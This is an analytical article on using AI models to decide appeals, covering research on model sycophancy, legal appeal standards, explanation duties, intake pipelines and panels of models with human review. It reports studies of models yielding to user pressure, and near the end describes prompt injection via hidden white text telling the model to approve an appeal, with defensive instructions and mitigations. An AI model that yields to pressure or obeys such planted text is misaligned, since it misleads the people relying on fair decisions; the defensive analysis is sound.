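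The researchers checked whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it never got wrong, and then showed it the wrong choice as if it were its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over the kinds of advice. It was therefore not just copying, though it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to criticism even when it could see its first answer. After they subtracted the confidence it gained from seeing the answer, it still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. This overreaction and Gemma's attachment to its visible first answer partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low when that choice was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible. Removing only the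 attachment would therefore leave the overreaction with nothing to offset it.

Asking the model how sure it is may not reveal either fault. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

### What an operator can use

Many operators use a model through its developer's servers and cannot see or change its weights. They can still write its instructions and decide how long it may reason.

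Instructions that warn only against agreeing with the user have the same weakness as one-sided training. Shapira and colleagues tested two such instructions on Claude and GPT models. The more an instruction reduced a model's deference to users, the more it reduced the model's use of trustworthy sources, with a correlation of 0.87. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gentler instruction cut how often the model yielded to plain pushback from 85% to 25%, but only from 90% to 79% when the user attached an argument. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57% to 36%. Lee found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, but tried this only with short replies.

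An instruction that covers both evidence and pressure looks more promising. He and colleagues wrote one that distinguished supplied information from unsupported claims, and used it in conversations where the model had already answered. When Qwen3.8-27B was then given a wrong claim together with a passage that disagreed with it, the model followed the passage 61% of the time with the instruction and 31% without it. SPAE reached 75%. The instruction improved the result on all five models and requires almost no extra resources, so it is a sensible place to start. For appeals, the instruction would have to specify what should change a decision as clearly as what should not.

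Allowing longer replies is also easy to try, and it fits the earlier finding that models which reason before answering hold their verdicts better. Longer replies take more time and computing power, and an operator should make sure that the token limit leaves the model room to finish. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of its right answers when it hit the limit, compared with 12% when it finished, although the questions that needed long replies were probably also harder.

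Operators who run an open-weight model can use attention steering or fine-tuning. Steering with SPAE needs no new training, but someone has to modify the software that runs the model and use trial cases to choose the steering strengths. Fine-tuning needs many past appeals, both justified and unjustified, with answers more reliable than the original outcomes. Training Qwen3-8B against pressure made it yield more, which is a reason to measure both the correction rate and the corruption rate before using a fine-tuned model.

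None of these experiments used real appeals. Most of the questions had one accepted answer, while many appeals concern borderline cases. The pressure was usually a sentence or two, so we don't know whether the gains would last through ten turns with the kind of adaptive persuader that changed more than half of the two-way verdicts in Meta's study. Even He and colleagues' hardest test differs from an appeal, because the pressure and the information supported different answers and a model could succeed by siding with the document against the user. An appellant's documents and anger usually support the same result, so the reviewer has to decide whether the documents would be enough on their own.

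## Rules that appeal courts and exam boards use

Courts have always had to deal with losing parties who want another try. Procedure limits what appeal judges may consider and how wrong a decision must be before they may change it, so courts don't rely only on the judges being hard to persuade. An operator can put similar limits on a model, but some of the reasons for them apply only in a courtroom.

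### How wrong a decision must be

The standard of review sets how wrong an initial decision must be before a reviewer may change it. Drawing on a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, the law firm Bona Law describes three main standards in US federal courts. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh (*de novo*), overturn findings of fact only for clear error, and overturn discretionary decisions only for abuse of discretion.

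Suppose a builder sues a customer for payment. The trial judge rules that the law requires written notice of any delay, finds that the builder never sent one, and refuses to give the builder an extra week to file a document. The appeal judges interpret the law for themselves and replace the trial judge's ruling on it if they disagree. They may suspect that the builder did send a notice, but they have to leave the finding alone unless they are firmly convinced that it was a mistake. They uphold the refusal of the extra week if a reasonable judge could have made it.

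Each standard has its own reason. A ruling on the law affects later cases, so the higher court should get it right. The trial judge heard the witnesses, so is better placed to say what happened. Whether to allow the extra week has no single right answer, so an appeal judge who would have allowed it would not be correcting a mistake by overturning the refusal.

A demanding standard of review can also become an excuse for not examining an appeal properly. According to Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011), a federal appeal judge who sees that the standard is clear error knows that the court should probably uphold the decision. If the standard is abuse of discretion, "you don't really have to bother reading the briefs". The column exaggerates for effect, but a model told to uphold anything that isn't clearly wrong could also stop examining appeals properly, much as models trained only to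 resist pressure stopped accepting good corrections.

### Holding the parties to the first hearing

English civil courts normally review the earlier decision instead of hearing the case again. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 52*, the rules for civil appeals, the court allows an appeal if the decision was wrong, or if a serious irregularity made it unjust. It does not normally accept evidence that the lower court didn't have, which lawyers call a closed record. This gives both sides a reason to produce all their evidence at the trial, and stops the loser from reading the judgment and then looking for whatever was missing. Chambers and Partners' *Taking care of the fresh evidence* describes a company that wanted to show on appeal that paying £400,000 a year to run a fish shop in London's Edgware Road made no commercial sense. The courts refused to consider this because the company could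 have raised it at the trial.

The same goes for arguments. A party who notices a mistake during the trial should object while the judge can still fix it. Without this rule, a lawyer could keep quiet and save the mistake for an appeal in case the client lost. If a judge accepts a letter that the rules of evidence exclude, and nobody objects, a US appeal court will usually disregard the mistake. The exception, according to doc.surf's *Standard of review*, is an obvious error that probably had a significant effect on the outcome.

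An error may not overturn a decision even if somebody objected to it. If five other documents proved the same thing as the letter, the error was harmless and the decision stands, because a new trial would cost money and end the same way. In England, when an irregularity has affected the fairness of a trial, the court asks whether there is "a real danger that this has influenced the outcome", a test quoted in the High Court's *Ashley Peters v Mary Joseph*. Operators should be careful about treating an error as harmless. If a post clearly broke one rule but the removal notice cites another, the user will spend the appeal arguing about the wrong rule.

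Finality means that a dispute ends at some point, even though some final decisions are wrong. In England, appellants normally have 21 days to file. A second appeal must have a real prospect of success and raise an important point of principle or practice, unless there is some other compelling reason to hear it. After that, the higher courts reopen a case only in exceptional circumstances, to avoid real injustice, and when no other effective remedy exists. People can then sell a house or spend money that was in dispute without worrying that the case will start again.

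US law has an unusually direct ban on repeated claims by prisoners. A state prisoner always gets one chance to challenge a conviction in federal court. In *Banister v. Davis* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that a later application may not repeat any claim from an earlier one. It may make a new claim only if that claim relies on a new constitutional rule that applies retroactively, or on facts that the prisoner could not have discovered before and that would establish innocence.

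### New evidence after a decision

The leading English case on new evidence arose from the sale of a bungalow. In 1952, James Ladd agreed to buy it from Mr Marshall for £2,500, the highest price the authorities allowed. After the sale fell through, Ladd sued for the return of another £1,000, which he claimed to have paid secretly in cash. Marshall denied receiving it, his wife testified that she could not remember, and the judge believed Marshall. After divorce proceedings began, she said that she had seen Ladd pay the money and had been too afraid to say so.

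In the Court of Appeal's *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), Lord Justice Denning set three conditions for accepting new evidence:

1. The party could not have obtained it for the trial with reasonable diligence.
2. It would probably have an important influence on the result, though it need not be decisive.
3. It is apparently credible, though it need not be beyond dispute.

*Conditions for new evidence on appeal* records that the court refused to hear the wife's new account and dismissed the appeal. Her account failed the third condition, because a witness who admits lying in court is not usually credible the second time.

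The second and third conditions fit the likelihood ratio described earlier, which is high for important evidence and lower if the evidence may be forged. The first condition is mainly an incentive to prepare properly, since a document can prove that a decision was wrong even if the appellant should have found it sooner. Late evidence still deserves some extra suspicion, because a forger who has read the judgment knows what to forge.

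The High Court faced that possibility in *Peters v Joseph*. A man argued that his late father had owned 99% of the family home and left that share to him. His mother said the document recording the 99% share was a forgery, and the trial judge agreed. Within weeks, the son produced letters from a briefcase in the loft, emails from his father's computer and more emails from an uncle. In them, his mother appeared to complain about having only 1%. She said these were forgeries too.

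The judge found the new documents important and apparently credible, but was less sure about diligence, because the uncle had already supplied key documents in 2021 and the son had not asked him for others until after the trial. The judge accepted the evidence anyway, partly because no court had ordered the two sides to disclose their documents before the trial. Even with all three conditions met, the judge also had to weigh finality against reaching the right result.

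After accepting the documents, the judge set aside the finding of forgery and sent the question back for a second trial. He did not declare the son the winner, because he had seen only extracts of the trial evidence and the mother needed a fair chance to challenge the letters. Webb and Cannings (2026), in *Cache in the attic*, quote him calling a second trial "highly undesirable", because neither side could really afford it.

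US federal courts also require diligence, but they let the party go back to the judge who decided the case. Under Rule 59(e), a party has 28 days to ask for reconsideration, with no extensions. *Banister v. Davis* explains that courts will not consider arguments or evidence that the party could have raised earlier. They may consider newly discovered evidence, although it rarely turns up within 28 days. Rule 60(b) allows up to a year for a request based on evidence that the party could not have found in time with reasonable diligence, but the judgment stays in force in the meantime. Reconsideration can be very quick, as in Banister's case, where the judge refused it after five days in a single paragraph.

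### Appeals that accept new evidence freely

Many appeals against officials and insurers instead allow new evidence and a fresh decision. In Britain, someone refused a disability benefit can appeal to a tribunal that decides the case afresh and can accept medical reports that the benefits office never saw. The tribunal must ignore changes since the original decision, so a new report on the claimant's health at that time counts but a later decline does not. US rules for employer health plans require the plan to consider any documents the patient submits on appeal, even if they were not part of the original claim, and to give no deference to the first refusal. If the patient later goes to court, the judge often considers only the documents that the plan had.

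These appeals allow new evidence because the first decision is usually made from a form, without a hearing. The claimant may not learn which fact mattered until the claim is refused, so the appeal is the first real chance to prove it. Barring new evidence on appeal is fair only if people have already had that chance.

This matters for AI adjudicators because when a classifier removes a post, the user has usually had no chance to say anything. The shop accused of selling counterfeit trainers could not have sent its invoice earlier, because nobody had asked for one. If the platform applied a closed record to the first appeal, the shop would never get to present its evidence.

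### Marking errors in English exams

Exam reviews rarely raise this problem, since candidates cannot add to their answers after the exam. The question is instead when one examiner's judgement may replace another's. According to a comparison by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, an older system allowed differences of academic opinion to change a mark. Since 2016, reviewers have been allowed to change a mark only to correct a marking error. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* defines this as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" given the answer, the mark scheme and the exam board's procedures.

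The reviewer checks each question for administrative errors, such as an unmarked answer. If the marking leaves no room for judgement, the reviewer corrects any wrong mark. If it calls for judgement, the reviewer corrects any mistake that involved no judgement, then asks whether the examiner's judgement was unreasonable, for example because it was far too strict. If the judgement was reasonable, the mark stays. The reviewer must start from the mark under challenge and may not consider whether the candidate's preferred mark would be better. Even an eloquent case for a higher mark therefore fails unless it shows that the existing mark was unreasonable.

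Suppose an essay marked out of 25 would get 16 from 10% of trained examiners, 17 from 20%, 18 from 40%, 19 from 20%, and 20 from 10%. All of these marks are reasonable. The candidate needs 19 for a higher grade.

| First marking | Result under Ofqual's rule | Result of fresh re-marking |
|---|---|---|
| 17, with no mistake | Stays at 17 | 16 to 20, with a 30% chance of at least 19 |
| 17, but the examiner missed a page worth 2 marks | Rises to 19 | 16 to 20, with a 30% chance of at least 19 |
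| 12, far too strict | Rises to a reasonable mark | 16 to 20, with a 30% chance of at least 19 |

In the first row, fresh re-marking gives the candidate a 30% chance of a better grade even though nothing went wrong in the original marking, and a second re-marking would raise that to 51%. Ofqual objects that this is unfair to candidates who received a similar mark and did not ask for a review. However, a fresh mark would on average be closer to the essay's average mark of 18 (0.8 marks away) than the original is (1 mark away). The rule leaves some candidates with an unluckily low mark so that asking for a review does not itself bring an advantage.

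It could also produce a jump at the edge of the reasonable range. If an examiner gave this essay 15 and the reviewer re-marked it at 18, the candidate would overtake somebody who got 16 for an equally good essay. Ofqual tells reviewers to re-mark only as far as needed to remove the effect of the unreasonable judgement, which may limit such jumps.

Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers the summer 2025 exams, which students mostly take at 16 and 18. Schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades. About 24% of the challenged grades changed (1.1% of all grades), almost all upwards. Marks change more often than grades, because many mark changes don't cross a grade boundary. Tes calculated in *How many exam grades include marking errors?* that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the papers and other components they reviewed.

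Reviewers may apply the rule more strictly on some papers than on others. In the essay example, fresh re-marking would change the mark of 17 in 80% of cases. In one large GCSE English language paper, reviewers changed only 17% of about 42,700 marks, which suggests that they mostly left reasonable marks alone. In an economics paper from the same board, they changed 76% of about 235 marks. The original marking may have been much worse in economics, or the reviewers may have been re-marking, and it is unclear from these figures which explanation is right.

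Ofqual has had trouble enforcing the rule. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reports that the number of GCSE grades changed after review rose by 52% to 73,840 in 2017. Ofqual pressed the boards to correct only errors. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* later announced a planned fine for the exam board Pearson over its reviews from 2016 to 2019. If trained examiners can be slow to stop re-marking, an operator shouldn't assume that a model will follow such a rule just because it is in the prompt.

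### Which reasons still apply to a model

The judge in *Peters v Joseph* deferred to the trial judge on the facts because he had not read and heard everything that the trial judge had. A second trial may also cost more than the parties can afford. When a model decides from the file alone, a second model can read the whole file at little cost. Both reasons for deference then largely disappear, which favours fresh review. They remain where a person saw something that the file records poorly, such as the damage to a car.

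Ofqual's objection to a second opinion applies to AI decisions, because model verdicts vary from run to run. If a model decides a borderline case for the appellant in 40% of runs, three fresh reviews would give the appellant a 78% chance of winning at least once, with no new evidence.

Before any appeal, the operator could run every case many times and announce the majority verdict as the initial decision. With nine independent runs, the appellant in this example would win 27% of the time, and with 101 runs, about 2%. People who never appeal would get the same protection from bad luck, which answers Ofqual's concern about fairness. More runs cannot correct a model that consistently misreads a rule, so appellants would still need a way to point out such mistakes and, in some cases, a different reviewer.

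An operator using a model can also apply a standard of review without asking the reviewer to defer. The operator could have the model decide the case afresh many times without seeing the initial decision, and reverse only if, say, 80% of the verdicts go the other way. This avoids the boost in confidence that Gemma showed when it could see its own earlier answer. The percentage would measure how consistently the model disagrees with the initial decision, not the probability that the decision was wrong, so the operator would have to check the threshold against cases with reliable answers.

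Harmless error is easier to investigate when an AI made the decision. A court has to imagine how a trial would have gone without the mistake, but an operator can remove the mistake from the file and run the case again. If a model refused an insurance claim after accidentally reading another patient's scan, the operator could run the case a hundred times without the scan to see whether it had affected the decision, though this would not show whether the refusal was right.

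When a review reveals a failure that may have affected other candidates, Ofqual requires the exam board to take all reasonable steps to find out whether it did. AI operators have even more reason to do this, because a model that misapplies a rule in one case has probably misapplied it in many others, and rerunning those cases takes little work. The people affected should not each have to appeal.

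Strict rules on late evidence suit AI appeals less well, because they are hard on people without lawyers. The son in *Peters v Joseph* had received no legal advice when he failed to ask his uncle for more emails, and the High Court did not regard the lack of advice as necessarily a good excuse. His mother, who represented herself in the appeal, disputed his account of where the computer had been, but she had filed no evidence in reply, so the judge took his account at face value.

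Most people who appeal against a removed post or a refused claim will know little about procedure. An operator could still require new evidence to be important and credible, but apply the diligence condition only after telling the person what evidence is missing and giving them time to send it. English courts already apply the conditions more flexibly in children's cases, as the Expert Witness Institute's *Re T (Fresh Evidence on Appeal)* notes. A stricter rule is easier to defend in a construction arbitration, where both companies had the chance to file their documents before the decision and the winner needs to know when it can safely spend the money.

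## Giving reasons and taking in the appeal

Suppose the platform tells the shop with the counterfeit trainers only that its post broke the rules. The shop might reply with a long letter about its reputation, photographs of its premises and reviews from happy customers, but not think to send the manufacturer's invoice. The reviewer may even count the missing invoice against it. Whether a reviewer sees any evidence therefore depends partly on how the platform explains its initial decision, and partly on what happens to the appeal before it reaches the reviewer.

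### The duty to give reasons

In the European Union, platforms have had to explain their moderation decisions since February 2024. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends an account, for breaking the law or the service's terms. The service must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to contest the decision.

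Compliance is patchy, according to two German campaign groups. In a complaint about YouTube, GFF argues that a standard reply that refers only generally to the terms of service is inadequate, because users need the exact reason to decide whether to change their behaviour or challenge the decision. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes incomplete feedback and missing reference numbers. Users can hardly follow up on a decision without a reference number. HateAid also suspects TikTok and X of undisclosed large-scale automation, because their processing times were so uniform.

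Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a "high-risk" system and affects the person significantly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment and access to essential services, but not content moderation. *Recital 171* (DATUREX, 2024), an official note to the Act, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

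People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amendments the EU adopted that summer did not postpone Article 86. However, they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. On a literal reading, the right exists but applies to no systems until then. Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111, set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market at that point only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

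EU data protection law already fills part of the gap by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, according to a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment was reached.

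### Reasons that are true but do not help

An explanation can be clear, specific and true but still send the person in the wrong direction. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, was given the rules and the application and explained that the assets were over the limit. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

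Arunkumar tested how often this happens with seven sets of rules. Four control access to software systems, and the other three decide who can get food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. Arunkumar turned each set into a program that gives an exact decision and can therefore show whether any change would get a request allowed. Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 invented refusals.

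A reason, in this framework, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that an explanation cites and that the person could change while still asking for the same thing. Some change to those facts will get the request allowed exactly when

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every reason } R,$$

that is, when the explanation cites at least one fact from every reason. In the housing case, the assets are one reason and the home is another, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails. Naming one reason is enough if all the reasons have a fact in common. This was true of one set of access rules, where every reason involved the user's role. In the other six sets, when a refusal had two or more reasons, naming a single correct one was useless in at least 95% of cases.

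When a refusal had several reasons, the five strongest models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of their explanations. Mid-sized open-weight models did so in 44% to 97%, and small ones in 23% to 70%. Letting four of the open-weight models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, even the strongest models averaged only 84%.

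These figures come from a lenient test, because an explanation passes if *any* change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also had 13 models, most of them small, address their explanations to the person, and then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. The request succeeded in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

An operator who asked a model judge to check such explanations could easily miss the problem. Three judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When we compare an explanation that would help with one that wouldn't, the helpful one had the higher rating 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. This is partly to be expected, since an incomplete explanation can still be true. But the ratings were also close to chance at identifying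 explanations that named a reason the rules had really applied.

The judges did much better when asked instead to rate whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed. The figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma 4 31B, but only to 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. Operators should check such a judge against cases with known answers before relying on it.

Arunkumar's applicants change their circumstances and apply again, while an appellant usually argues that the decision was wrong on the facts at the time. But the same logic applies whenever a decision has several independent grounds. If the platform removed the shop's post both for advertising counterfeits and for linking to a banned website, the invoice can refute only the counterfeiting ground, and the removal stands. A useful notice would therefore list every ground that is sufficient by itself, with the fact behind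 it and the kind of evidence that would refute it.

Asking for every rule improved the explanations of all 14 open-weight models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points, but made the answers longer and mostly less precise. Computing the reasons from the rules and having the model put them into words works better. Three small models given the full list cited enough facts 95% of the time on average. Moderation rules are often too vague for this. In those cases, the operator could at least promise to let the appellant answer any new ground before upholding a decision on it.

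Cheats can also use a full list to learn what to fake or avoid. Arunkumar accepts that this matters for access to software, but thinks that for benefits the harm of repeated refusals outweighs it. For the shop, I expect the platform would do better to name the invoice and check it properly than to hope that counterfeiters won't think to fake one.

### From the message to the file

The operator can prepare an appeal before any reviewer sees it. Experiments support some of the individual steps proposed below, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

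1. A form asks which ground in the notice the appellant disputes and what supports the appeal. The support can be a document, a witness or something already in the file.
2. A language model extracts the factual claims from whatever the appellant wrote, and quotes the passage behind each one.
3. The model compares each claim with the file and marks it as new, already known or contradicted.
4. The operator checks any new claim or document that could change the outcome with whoever issued it or holds the record.
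5. The model merges repeated claims.
6. The reviewer receives a short, neutral statement of what is in dispute, with the results of the checks.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for water damage from a pipe that burst on 9 March, because the policy lapsed on 1 March after the February premium failed to arrive. The policyholder sends three messages totalling 900 words. She calls the insurer thieves, writes four times that she has never missed a payment in twelve years, describes her ruined kitchen, mentions that her brother is a solicitor and threatens to go to the newspapers. Halfway through the second message, while complaining about the time she spent on hold, she adds that somebody called Dan took her card payment over the phone on 26 February, because her bank had replaced her account after a fraud.

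On the form, she ticks "the policy had not lapsed". Under supporting evidence she writes "ask Dan". The other steps then produce the following.

| Claim | Compared with the file | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| She has never missed a payment (four times) | Contradicted, as a direct debit failed on 15 February | Merged into one claim |
| Her bank replaced her account | New | Explains the failed debit, but does not show that she paid |
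| She paid by phone on 26 February | New, and decisive if true | The insurer asks its card processor |
| The water ruined her kitchen | Already known and undisputed | Left out of the statement |
| Her brother is a solicitor, and she will go to the newspapers | New | Left out, as it has no bearing on the lapse |

The card processor finds a payment of £41 from her card on 26 February. Dan had mistyped one digit of the policy number, so the money went to another customer's policy. The reviewer receives this statement:

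> Did the policyholder pay the February premium before 1 March? Her direct debit failed on 15 February. She says she paid by card over the phone on 26 February. The card processor confirms a payment of £41 from her card on that date, credited to a policy number that differs from hers by one digit.

The insurer should now reverse its decision, and would have had the same reason to do so if she had been polite. If the processor had found no payment, the statement would have recorded that, and her anger would not have changed the outcome. The insurer could then have asked her for a bank statement before upholding the refusal.

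Merging takes some care when other people write in. The statement should list her brother's account separately if he was in the room and heard her read out the card number, but not if he only repeats what she told him.

### Putting the dispute as a question

The statement opens with a question because of an experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each as assertions with the same content. For example, a question about which pasta is better became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Some versions added that the speaker believed the claim or was convinced of it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 versions, and two model judges scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

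Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, mostly between a plain statement and one with "I believe". Changing "I believe" to "I am convinced" added little.

Dubois and colleagues then tried converting assertions into questions. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about 81% when a separate model rewrote the assertion and passed on only the question. The odds fell by about 62% when the answering model rewrote the assertion itself, with the original still in view, and by about 46% when it was only told not to be sycophantic. These results favour using separate models for intake and review. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about 21%, so putting an appeal into the third person is probably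 not enough by itself.

Part of the effect comes from the scoring, because the judges looked for things like excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree, and a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. The topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models became more accurate. The users also supplied no evidence. An operator who adopts the method should check that the correction rate does not fall along with the corruption rate.

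A question can also be worded in the appellant's favour, as in "Should the insurer reverse its unfair decision?" The operator should fix the wording for each ground of appeal in advance, so that it does not depend on how the appellant worded the complaint.

### Lost facts and difficult forms

The most serious risk is that the intake model drops the decisive fact. In the insurance example, it could easily have treated the phone payment as part of the complaint about waiting on hold. In one of Arunkumar's tests, the model that extracted facts read explanations much tidier than an angry letter, and in 2% to 8% of them it still missed a fact that the text named word for word. In the earlier example, appeals corrected 240 of 300 wrong decisions. If intake lost the decisive fact in 5% of those 240 cases, 12 more people would be left with a wrong decision.

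The operator should therefore show appellants the statement and let them correct it before the review, as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does when it asks the parties to confirm its summary of their case. Many people will click "yes" without reading, so it may help to ask something more specific, such as which fact matters most and whether the statement includes it. The original messages should stay in the file, but reading them every time would expose the reviewer to the pressure again. A separate model could check them only for facts the statement omits, and staff could compare a random sample of statements with the originals to measure how often intake loses information.

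Forms put people at a disadvantage if they read poorly, use a second language or have a disability that makes typing hard. Each extra step also means some people don't appeal. In its preliminary findings on Meta and TikTok, the European Commission raised this concern about a related process, the reporting of illegal content. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* describes unnecessary steps and deceptive designs that may put users off. An operator can avoid much of this by accepting a free-form message or a phone call and having the intake model fill in the form. The form should also work without an attachment. An appeal over the breast cancer photographs needed no document, and a compulsory upload would have blocked it.

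### Forged documents and text addressed to the model

Checking documents at their source becomes more important as forgery gets easier. In the trainers example, 60% of genuine sellers and 30% of counterfeiters would send an invoice, and receiving one left the removal 67% likely to be right. Suppose the platform also asks the manufacturer to verify the invoice, and the manufacturer confirms 95% of genuine invoices and 2% of forged ones. Then 57% of genuine sellers and 0.6% of counterfeiters would have a confirmed invoice, a ratio of 95 to 1, and receiving one would leave the removal only about 4% likely to be right.

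The platform has to reach the manufacturer through contact details it finds independently, because a forger can put any phone number on an invoice. These checks cost money, so the platform can reasonably reserve them for documents that could change the outcome. Some documents cannot be checked, for example because the issuer has closed down. The reviewer should give these less weight but not ignore them, because otherwise honest people would lose their appeals over something they did not control.

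An appellant can also include text meant for the model, such as a line in white letters on a white page that tells it to approve the appeal. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model should treat the disputed post and everything the appellant submits, including text inside images and attachments, as material to assess and never as instructions.

Telling the model so is a start. One prompt that Shapira and colleagues tested told models to treat a user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". But such prompts also made models use good sources less, and a model that follows hidden text may ignore the warning too. It is safer to limit what the intake model can do. It should have no power to decide the appeal, and should return its results in fixed fields that software can check against the original. In the insurance example, only the program that queries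 the card processor should be able to mark the payment as confirmed. A hidden sentence could still make the intake model report a payment that never happened, but the query would find no record of it.

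## Who decides the appeal

Once the dispute over the burst pipe fits into a few sentences, the insurer can give it to the model that refused the claim, to one or more other models, or to a person. Each option helps prevent different mistakes.

| Reviewer | Guards against | Costs | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Slips that a second reading reveals | One more reply | It clings to its answer or gives way to the appellant |
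| Fresh instance that sees the initial decision | Pressure built up in the conversation | One reading of the file | It counts the initial decision as evidence |
| Fresh instance that does not see it | Pressure and anchoring on the initial decision | One reading of the file | The model has a blind spot |
| Different model | Blind spots peculiar to the first model | A second system to run and test | It is stricter or more lenient, but no more accurate |
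| Panel of models | Chance variation and one model's quirks | Several readings | The models share an error |
| Human | Errors common to models, and cases the rules did not foresee | Wages and waiting time | The person hurries or defers to the machine |

The same model in the same conversation is usually the weakest choice for deciding an appeal. In the earlier experiments, most models were more likely to change their answer when an objection came as a user's reply, and some were less likely to change an answer they could see. Using a fresh instance (a new run of the model with no memory of the conversation) removes the built-up pressure, but showing it the initial decision may make it less likely to change that decision.

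Hiding the initial decision from the reviewer also has a drawback, because many appeals attack reasoning that the reviewer then hasn't read. The operator can avoid this by first having a fresh instance decide the case without seeing the initial decision. If the results differ, another instance compares the two sets of reasons, shown in random order and without indicating which came first.

Using a fresh instance of the same model doesn't help if the model has a blind spot. Suppose it takes the word "knock-off" as an admission of counterfeiting, even when a shop is joking about a rival. Every fresh instance will probably make the same mistake. A different model may not, but it may be more lenient about counterfeits in general, and then shops that appeal get an easier standard than shops that don't. The operator can check for this by running both models on decisions nobody has appealed and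 comparing how often each finds a violation.

### Letting a panel decide and a person settle splits

One simple way to combine models and people is to have three different models decide the appeal without seeing the initial decision or each other's verdicts. If all three agree, their verdict stands; otherwise a person decides. This should direct people's time to the doubtful cases, because in Meta's study of model judges, disagreement among models was the best warning sign of an unstable verdict. If each model independently has a 40% chance of deciding a borderline appeal for the appellant, the three will split 72% of the time.

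How well the rule works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 appeals wrong, and the person gets 10% of the split cases wrong. The table compares models whose errors are independent with models that share half their errors, meaning all three get the same 50 appeals wrong.

| Out of 1,000 appeals | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
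| Panel agrees | 730 | 858 |
| Panel agrees on the wrong result | 1 | 50 |
| Panel splits and a person decides | 270 | 142 |
| Person decides wrongly | 27 | 14 |
| Total errors | 28 | 64 |

Shared errors more than double the total number of errors, yet they make the panel look better because the models agree more often and fewer cases need a person. An operator therefore can't treat frequent agreement as a sign of quality. A better check is to have an expert carefully re-decide 100 randomly chosen unanimous cases. The expert would find about six errors if the models share half their mistakes, and probably none if they share none.

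Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. An incomplete file can also cause shared errors. If the intake model leaves the policyholder's phone payment out of the summary, all three models will uphold the refusal, and so will a person who reads only the summary. The person should also get the original messages and record a provisional decision before seeing the models' verdicts, because knowing that the vote was two to one gives them an easy reason to side with the majority.

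### When a machine drafts and a person signs

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025, puts a person at the end of every case. It makes first decisions and doesn't hear appeals, but its human arbitrators are in much the same position as a reviewer who receives a model's proposed answer to an appeal. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

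1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI sets out the claims, the main issues and a timeline, and the parties comment on these for the arbitrator.
4. A human arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues, then gives feedback on its analysis of each one.
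5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it.

The cases are two-party construction disputes without hearings. They must also be of low value and raise no complex questions of fact or law, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm briefing. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards.

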